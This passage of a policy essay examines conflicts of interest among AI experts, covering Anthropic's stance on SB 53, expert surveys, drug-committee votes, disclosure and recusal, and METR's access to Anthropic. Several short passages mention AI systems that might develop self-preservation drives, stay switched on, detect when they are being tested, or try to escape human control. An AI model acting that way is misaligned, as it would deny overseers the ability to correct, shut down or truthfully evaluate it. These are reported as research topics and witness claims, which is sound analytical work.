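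Anthropic's record on the previous year's bill, SB 1047, doesn't look like a capture strategy either. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Anthropic gave it hesitant support only after securing changes, and Amodei told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports his later explanation that he had worried about precise tests going out of date. Companies facing regulation ordinarily ask for lighter rules. Anthropic's request fits the theory that companies warn for publicity somewhat better than the theory that they want to burden rivals, but it also fits a sincere belief that the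 first draft was clumsy.

Anthropic was the only major developer that supported SB 53 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). If frontier companies in general expected safety rules to protect them from start-ups, several of them should have supported the bill. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor in August 2025 urging him to avoid rules that might drive start-ups out of California. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said the letter was full of "misleading garbage" about the bill (AINews, *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*).

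The exemption does not rule out one version of the accusation, that SB 53 could favour Anthropic over less open rivals of its own size. The California expert report's recommendations could do the same. The advantage would be real but small when the requirement is to publish a document.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and helped smaller ones, and that whether a regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compared AI companies with restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules. This is the same point as Moss and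 Carpenter's calculation, in which a rule distorted by industry can still be better than no rule. Sacks also objected that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, and whether he is right about that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

People on both sides of the quarrel have financial interests, so looking for a disinterested side cannot settle it either. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic one of the good guys, is a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, runs a competitor, xAI. Sacks had investments in technology firms. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, but in 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so he has interests on both sides.

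### Surveys that compare company experts with academics

Public figures are a poor sample because journalists quote the people with the strongest views. Surveys are better evidence, and a few allow comparison by employer.

AI experts at universities and those at private companies differ most in how much they trust companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2024. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the company experts were not just more trusting in general.

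This is what one would expect if people go easy on their own employers. But a company engineer may also trust companies because she has seen her colleagues take care, and people who distrust companies are less likely to join one. The gap of 21 percentage points is also no wider than a gap between men and women among the same experts, which has no obvious financial cause. In that case, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI. Nearly two in five company experts lacked confidence in companies even though a company paid their salary. Pew counted all private employers together, so many of these experts probably did not work for a frontier company.

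Comparing company experts with academics also can't reveal the effect of an interest that both groups share. In the Pew survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the American public. A machine learning professor gains students, grants and consulting offers when AI does well. If this makes all experts a little too optimistic, the comparison would not show it.

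*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from University College London, found smaller differences. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, in 92 countries. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as predicted by the theory that they play down those risks. But similar shares in each sector thought that most people don't understand the risks, and that computer scientists understand them best.

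The question about training data is the best test because developers have a clear financial interest in the answer. Needing permission from everyone whose writing or pictures a model learns from would be extremely expensive for them. Yet 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics, a difference that O'Donovan and colleagues did not consider significant. Many of the industry researchers presumably work for firms that don't train models on other people's text, which weakens the test.

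The survey also asked people to name their biggest worry about AI. Company researchers were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%). These differences don't show a single corporate view, because people who worry about hype think AI's abilities are exaggerated, while people who worry about job losses think AI can do a lot. The difference on jobs may also be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories and counted a difference as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, so testing every category would produce two or three false differences between sectors.

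The researchers' concerns differed more by what they believed about the technology than by who employed them. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) was inevitable. Of these, 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who disagreed.

In Field's survey, 111 experts, about a tenth of those he emailed, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and they tended to consider catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

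| Statement (average rating, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

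In Field's survey, industry experts and academics gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed from both. Industry experts were a little more inclined to call the risks overstated, but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Both results are weak evidence, because the published percentages and averages imply that only about 14 industry experts and seven or eight safety researchers answered. With 14 people, chance alone can easily move an average by 0.3. Most of the safety researchers had also come through the fellowship that paid for the survey, and their careers depend on other people taking the risk seriously.

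Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about a risk read about it. Field gave respondents one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views. This is evidence against ignorance as the main cause of scepticism, but it is weak because respondents read for only a few minutes.

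How researchers phrase the question can affect survey results more than whom they ask. Only 3% of the people in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. Both results can be true, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. But an official who sees only one of these figures may think the risk fringe or urgent, depending on which one it is. The people who run the surveys also have views on the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the attention that existential risk gets, and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation that focuses on it.

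### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Pew and University College London both ran their surveys in 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. The most recent large survey of company staff is Anthropic's own, from August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

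Staff who own shares gain if investors believe such forecasts, and the company published them on 16 October, five weeks before its shares began trading. But the study also supports a more innocent explanation, that staff seem to reason about the economy much as other people do but have a different experience of what AI can do. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

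Anthropic compared its staff with the general public, but a comparison with outside experts who use the same tools would have been the most useful. The questions were also mostly about how capable AI will become, which is only half of the dispute about risk, since an engineer can expect AI to win Nobel prizes and still think it safe.

### Selection, inside knowledge and values

Even a clear difference between company experts' and academics' views on AI risk would not show that money caused it, because people choose their employers partly by what they already believe. Someone who thinks frontier AI should not exist rarely applies for a job building it, which would make company staff less worried than academics. Selection can have the opposite effect at Anthropic because its founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*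 (Nolan, 2026).

Company staff also know things that outsiders don't. They use new models months before the public and may see failures that no paper describes. This could make them more or less worried than academics, depending on what they see. Values matter too, since two experts who agree on every probability can still disagree about a rule if one cares more about the diseases that faster progress might cure.

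These causes are hard to tell apart. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that, among AI developers' employees, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees usually own more shares, so this counts against the idea that owning shares makes people downplay risk, but it fits the idea that owners talk up the danger to advertise the product. Inside knowledge could also explain the pattern, since senior staff see more, and so could selection, since the earliest employees may have joined when the company attracted mostly worried people.

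Researchers could separate the causes with better studies that survey the same people before they join a company, while they work there and after they have sold their shares. If selection plays a role, future employees should already differ from their classmates before they are hired. An effect of money should appear as the stake grows and fade after the sale, while the effect of knowledge gained on the job should remain.

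Researchers could also compare employees who joined the same AI company at different times. These companies have grown so fast that two engineers hired a year apart for the same work may own stakes of very different value. If the richer engineers consistently held different views about regulation, differences in knowledge would be an unlikely explanation, although the company might have attracted a different kind of person by the second year.

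An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same safety report on an unnamed model, tell half of each group that their own employer built it and the other half that a rival did, and ask whether the model is safe to release. Random assignment would make the two halves about equal in selection, knowledge and values, so any difference in their answers would come from which company they were told built the model, through money or loyalty.

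### Votes on American drug committees

The nearest real example comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs. Committee members hear the same evidence and vote on the same questions, but some have financial ties to the drug's maker or its competitors. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

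Members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. Their odds were 1.49 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker but for no competitor, the odds were about five times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

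This design removes some of the doubts about the AI surveys, since everyone in the room had seen the same evidence. It doesn't remove selection bias, because a drug company is likely to invite doctors who already favour its products onto its advisory board. The effect on decisions may be smaller than the effect on votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) recalculated earlier FDA committee votes without the conflicted members. This usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it never changed which side had the majority.

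For AI, the result suggests that an expert who advises only OpenAI is a greater worry than one who advises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least when the question is whether one company's model is safe to release. This doesn't apply to a rule for the whole industry, because ties to a drug's maker and to its competitors bias an expert in opposite directions, whereas rival AI companies would probably have similar interests in such a rule.

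### How much an interested expert's word is worth

A ministry has to decide how to interpret an expert's advice without waiting for better studies. Probability theory can help if the ministry can estimate how the expert's interest affects what she says.

Suppose officials think a rule is as likely to be needed as not. A neutral expert says "no rule needed" with probability 0.9 if the rule is not needed and 0.2 if it is. For an expert who would lose money from the rule, those probabilities are 0.98 and 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

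When the neutral expert says that no rule is needed, the officials should raise the probability they assign to that from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. When the interested expert says the same thing, they should raise it only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.6), or 62%, because she would be quite likely to say so even if a rule were needed.

A statement that a rule is needed is instead stronger evidence when it comes from the interested expert. The neutral expert says so with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, so her statement raises belief in the need for a rule to 89%. For the interested expert, those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.02, and belief rises to 95%.

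| The expert's statement | Belief that it is true, if she is neutral | Belief that it is true, if she would lose from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No rule needed" | 82% | 62% |
| "Rule needed" | 89% | 95% |

Officials should not ignore the interested expert, because when she advises against her own interest, she is more convincing than a neutral colleague. But she gives that advice in only 21% of cases, while the neutral expert gives it in 45%. Officials would be right 85% of the time if they always followed the neutral expert and 69% of the time if they always followed the interested one.

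### When people dispute which way the interest points

The calculation depends on knowing which answer the expert's interest favours. That is easy to tell for a tobacco company's scientist, but Sacks and Amodei disagree about it in the case of an Anthropic researcher who warns of extinction.

Someone who thinks companies lose from regulation will treat the researcher's warning as a statement against interest and become 95% confident that the rule is needed. Someone who shares Sacks's view will think the researcher gains from alarm and would say "rule needed" with probability 0.98 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. That person should become only 62% confident. Both have reasoned correctly from the same warning, but they disagree more than they did before hearing it.

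Even a little doubt about whether the researcher would gain or lose from a rule makes a warning much weaker evidence. If officials see a 90% chance that the researcher would lose and a 10% chance that the researcher would gain, the warning leaves them 85% sure that it is true, which is less than if it came from a neutral expert. If they think the two are equally likely, they end up 69% sure. A warning against the speaker's interest is strong evidence only because a false one would be rare, and a small chance that the speaker profits from false alarms is enough to remove that advantage.

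This affects how to read statements by people who still work at the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. If regulation would cost the signatories money, the letter is strong evidence that their concern is sincere. Under Sacks's theory it is much weaker evidence, though asking for tools to slow development would be an odd way for staff at several competing companies to advertise their products.

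### Staff who resign and warn

An expert who gives up an interest can reduce the uncertainty about whether it shapes their views. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and publicly warned that the company and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mitchell reported that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. If his grant vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have earned him an eighth of it.

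In the example above, giving up the shares should bring the two kinds of reader closer to agreement. A reader who suspected Coxon of advertising should move from 62% towards 89%, because he is now more like a neutral expert. A reader who was impressed that he spoke against his own interest should go down slightly, from 95% towards 89%, because he no longer has that interest. Neither should move all the way to 89%, because Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He criticised both companies, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to help one at the other's expense.

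Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger known risk in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so he may have lost nothing. But the loss he expected when he refused is what matters for judging his sincerity.

Other departures are weaker evidence about the influence of money. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also issued a warning when he left in early 2026 (Northeast Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits*). Mitchell noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They gave up future pay but could warn the public and remain rich.

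People who make a sacrifice to warn about AI risk show that they are sincere, but they can still be wrong. Those who resign are likely to be the most worried people in the company, whatever the average view is. They may also gain from the warning later, through a following, a book or a job at an organisation that works on AI risk. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenarios of rapid and dangerous progress. That is reasonable given his beliefs, but it gives him a professional interest in the subject that he didn't have in the same form at OpenAI.

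Some employees of large companies will also resign with public warnings even if their company's models are safe. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning this way in a given year if the models are safe, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if they are dangerous. A safe company should expect five such resignations a year and a dangerous one 15. The chance of at least one is over 99% in both cases, so a single resignation is almost no evidence of which kind of company it is, even if 100 million people read about it. The number of resignations would be much stronger evidence if employees decided independently. Coxon urged other researchers to follow him, so later resignations may be partly due to his.

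A departing employee's account can be more valuable than the fact that he left. Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and that people who work with them see this every day. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said in his response to Coxon that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of competitors, a statement that is more credible because it runs counter to his overall warning.

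### Why an interest does not refute an argument

These adjustments apply to an expert's word, which the listener has to take on trust, but not in the same way to an argument that the listener can check. If a tobacco company's statistician points out an arithmetical error in a study, it is an error regardless of who pays her. Amodei's claim that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in revenue is easy to check against the law, and knowing his interest in the answer doesn't help with that check.

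Explaining why someone holds a view also doesn't show that the view is false. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be wrong, which he called "Bulverism". In Yandle's story, the bootleggers' profits didn't affect whether drinking on Sundays was harmful. Similarly, extinction may be a serious risk even if Anthropic gained customers by talking about it, and state laws may be a bad way to regulate AI even if Sacks held shares in start-ups that gain from light regulation.

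Most advice that a ministry receives combines reasoning that officials can check with evidence they have to take on trust. When a company's expert argues that a model is safe because 200 attempts to get its help with a biological weapon failed, an official can judge whether that conclusion follows. But she can't see whether the company made another 50 attempts that succeeded, or chose tests it expected the model to pass. The company's interest in the outcome is a reason for her to ask for the full list of tests and to have someone else repeat a few of them. If the repeated tests give the same results, the company's interest hardly matters.

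## Disclosure, recusal and independent sources of expertise

Officials can repeat some of a company's tests, but they must still take much of what experts tell them on trust. Governments usually respond to an expert's conflict of interest by making her disclose it or keeping her out of decisions it could affect. They can also seek the same knowledge from people who don't have the conflict.

### What disclosure does to advice

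Disclosure takes little effort, and most people would expect it at least to do no harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, examined the jars up close and suggested a value to an estimator. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters disclosed this to the estimators in only one of those two.

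| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice more biased, with advisers raising their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by $6.02 instead of $3.35, but this offset only two-thirds of the increase. Estimators earned the least, and advisers the most, when the conflict was disclosed.

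Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and they may feel free to serve their own interests once they have given fair warning. The follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found support for both.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let listeners punish advisers at some cost to themselves, and disclosure then reduced the bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict turned it down more often, and their advice improved. This may be the best argument for disclosure in AI policy, because an expert who doesn't want to declare her shares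 can sell them before she takes the job.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

Even specialists may not know how to use a disclosure. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed authors' declarations of interest to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and withheld them from the rest. They found no detectable difference in how the two groups rated the papers.

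A ministry should have some advantages over the students in the coin experiment, because it can stop consulting an expert who misleads it and her colleagues can object to what she says. But its officials would find it harder to work out how much to discount her advice. If they know only that an adviser owns shares in Anthropic, they can't tell whether the holding is worth $5,000 or $2.4 million, and they may disagree about whether she would gain or lose from a rule. The experiments suggest some inexpensive improvements. The ethics office, not the adviser, could tell officials about the holding and its size, and officials could make up their minds after she has left the room.

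Published declarations of interest also let journalists and legislators question a ministry's choice of adviser. They cannot scrutinise the UN's AI panel in this way while its members' declarations remain unpublished.

### When recusal works

Recusal works well when a decision affects one company and the expert's tie is to that company. Suppose a government office divides its testing time equally among five developers, and one of its testers used to work for one of them. If she recuses herself from testing her old employer's models, she can still do four-fifths of the work. But her old employer could also benefit if a close rival's model fails a test. If the office also excludes her from testing close rivals' models, she may have little left to do.

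An official recused from one company has even less room to work on a rule for the whole industry, because she can't leave out the part that applies to that company. The British government met this problem when it widened Matt Clifford's recusal for his last weeks as chair of the research agency ARIA. According to McDonald, Clifford was to avoid any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. Someone would therefore have had to judge how a large part of the agency's business would affect Anthropic.

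Recusal also starts late in the decision process. By the time an official must sit out a meeting on a proposal, her colleagues may have spent months relying on her account of what is technically possible. Ian Hogarth of AISI dealt with this better by selling his AI investments, which removed the financial interest from every stage of his work.

A government could exclude every expert with ties to AI companies, but American drug regulators found such exclusions difficult even though they could recruit from the whole medical profession. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to grant fewer conflict-of-interest waivers to members of its advisory committees each year. Officials complained that they struggled to fill seats, and Congress dropped the limits in 2012. A study that the agency commissioned from the consultancy Eastern Research Group had found that members who needed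 waivers tended to have more expertise than those who didn't.

The pool of experts is much smaller in frontier AI. A panel of 15 might have five members who have trained a frontier model, four of whom own shares in a developer. Excluding those four would reduce conflicts of interest, but the panel's conclusions on training would then depend on one member, and the other ten couldn't tell when that member was wrong. The panel would probably do better to keep the four as witnesses who answer questions in front of one another but don't draft or vote.

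### Rules for expert bodies

The European Union has one of the strictest rules. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can also formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which sets out how the panel works, allows up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and the Act requires their declarations of interests to be public.

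A strict rule makes sense for a panel whose alert can start an investigation of a particular company. But a "provider of AI systems" could be a firm that makes scheduling software for hospitals, so the rule excludes many people with no connection to a frontier company. It also means nobody on the panel currently works where frontier models are trained.

Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, but the report's writers decide what to change. A company engineer can therefore correct a technical mistake without controlling the conclusion. The writers come mostly from universities and nonprofits, and about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes reviewers' comments and the replies to them. This practice would suit AI reports too,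 because readers can judge companies' comments only if they can see them.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), from Oxford, recommended a third design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Its main committee would have 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Four working groups of the same size would cover particular subjects, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. A separate advisory council of large developers and smaller firms would meet at least three times a year and comment on the main report during drafting. The council could add footnotes if its members all agreed.

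The main committee needs stricter membership than the groups because of its voting rules. The groups would approve their reports by a two-thirds majority. Blocking a report in a group of 15 would take six members, so the three with industry ties couldn't do it alone. The main committee would have to agree unanimously, so a single company employee on it would have a veto.

Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more of what they know if they have a regular forum for it. The forum would also make the companies' influence easier to see, since a footnote from the industry council would carry the council's name. The proposal bars the companies' current employees and well-paid consultants from the main committee. It expressly admits former employees but doesn't specify what happens if they still own shares. It also bars current government employees, which would exclude AISI's testers, even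 though they are among the few people outside the companies who have examined unreleased models.

Governments would keep considerable power in this design. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and could rewrite the final report by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues accept this because they think governments are more likely to act on a report they helped approve.

### Better pay and permanent staff

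A government that employs its own specialists for ten years depends less on staff lent by companies. Higher pay would help keep those specialists. Paying 50 technical specialists an extra £200,000 a year each would cost AISI £10 million annually, which is small compared with the £360 million it has received but more than the yearly budget of its American counterpart.

Even then, a specialist's £345,000 salary would be far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that some AISI staff gave up. The government doesn't need to match those packages, because some people already join for much less. A raise would matter most to people who would accept half their company salary but not a tenth of it. Higher pay would also make staff less dependent on their next job. A government could borrow the companies' method and pay part of the money as a bonus after four years, to give people a reason to stay.

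Pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by shares that recruits already own, and it can't keep their knowledge current. To stay current, public employees need to train models themselves. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, along with its training methods and data. Apertus was much less capable than frontier models, but by building it, engineers at public institutions learned what goes wrong in a large training run.

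### Duties to hand over information

Governments can get some of what they want from company insiders by passing laws that require companies to disclose information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as giving misleading information.

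California's SB 53 requires less. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise rarely learn about. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with a European maximum of $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

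SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions, which gives the company a reason not to redact something merely because it is embarrassing.

Disclosure duties reduce a ministry's need for company staff but don't remove it. Legislators can require only the facts they think to ask for, and a company can comply by sending thousands of pages, so the ministry needs someone who can tell which ones matter. A former company engineer is good at that, and her old loyalties are less of a problem when her colleagues can read the same documents.

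### Whistleblower protection

Employees sometimes know that a document is wrong or that their managers never wrote one. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so an agreement like the one OpenAI used before May 2024 could not lawfully stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

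The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who sees a failed safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts but might not cover a danger that no law forbids. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an online channel where people can report anonymously.

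Neither law pays whistleblowers, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same formula would achieve little under SB 53, since 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. Whistleblowers also come forward only when something has gone badly enough to upset them, so a ministry can't depend on them for routine advice.

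### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside tester with access to a company's internal data could have an insider's knowledge and still be independent of the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

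The first large result appeared on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR used performance data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

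Readers can't check how METR chose among these figures, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could "accelerate other AI developers". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

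That is a serious reason, since many people who worry about AI would not want rivals to learn how to move faster. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted report on the company. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy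 by 11 December and arguing that reasons against publishing the material do not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret (Byrne, 2026).

Byrne is right that the two are different, but every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a committee of politicians may not be the best judge of training data. AISI would be a more suitable recipient because its staff could check METR's reasoning and tell Parliament whether they agree, without revealing the evidence.

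METR's record suggests that its access to Anthropic has not made it reluctant to criticize the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later. On the same day as its November assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

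The terms of METR's work also changed over the autumn. When METR (2026) examined the model Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, reports that Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions, and that METR changed only minor wording and some methodology. METR based that review on a single company document. The heavy redactions came with the deepest access, as one would expect, because a tester who sees more secrets has more that she can't publish. So the people who gain most from such access are those who can read the full version, and so far they don't include any regulator.

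*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that companies still either run their own safety evaluations or pick the firms that do. Anthropic, for example, chose METR. The paper proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. An evaluator would then lose no income by displeasing a developer, but would still need a law or an agreement to gain access to the company.

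In the researcher Ajeya Cotra's view, even a perfectly independent tester would not be enough, because there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or reject (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Financial auditors can apply shared standards, but AI evaluators mostly have to use judgment, and nobody can develop common standards from those judgments while the evidence behind them stays hidden.

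### Independence inside government: CAISSI in 2026

Government-employed testers avoid many of these problems, but their own government can restrict them. At the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, Collin Burns lost the director's job in April 2026, within days of taking it, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of the centre's parent agency, NIST, at the end of June, took over as acting head. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

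By then the centre had also stopped publishing its reports. In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause public reports on the models it tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

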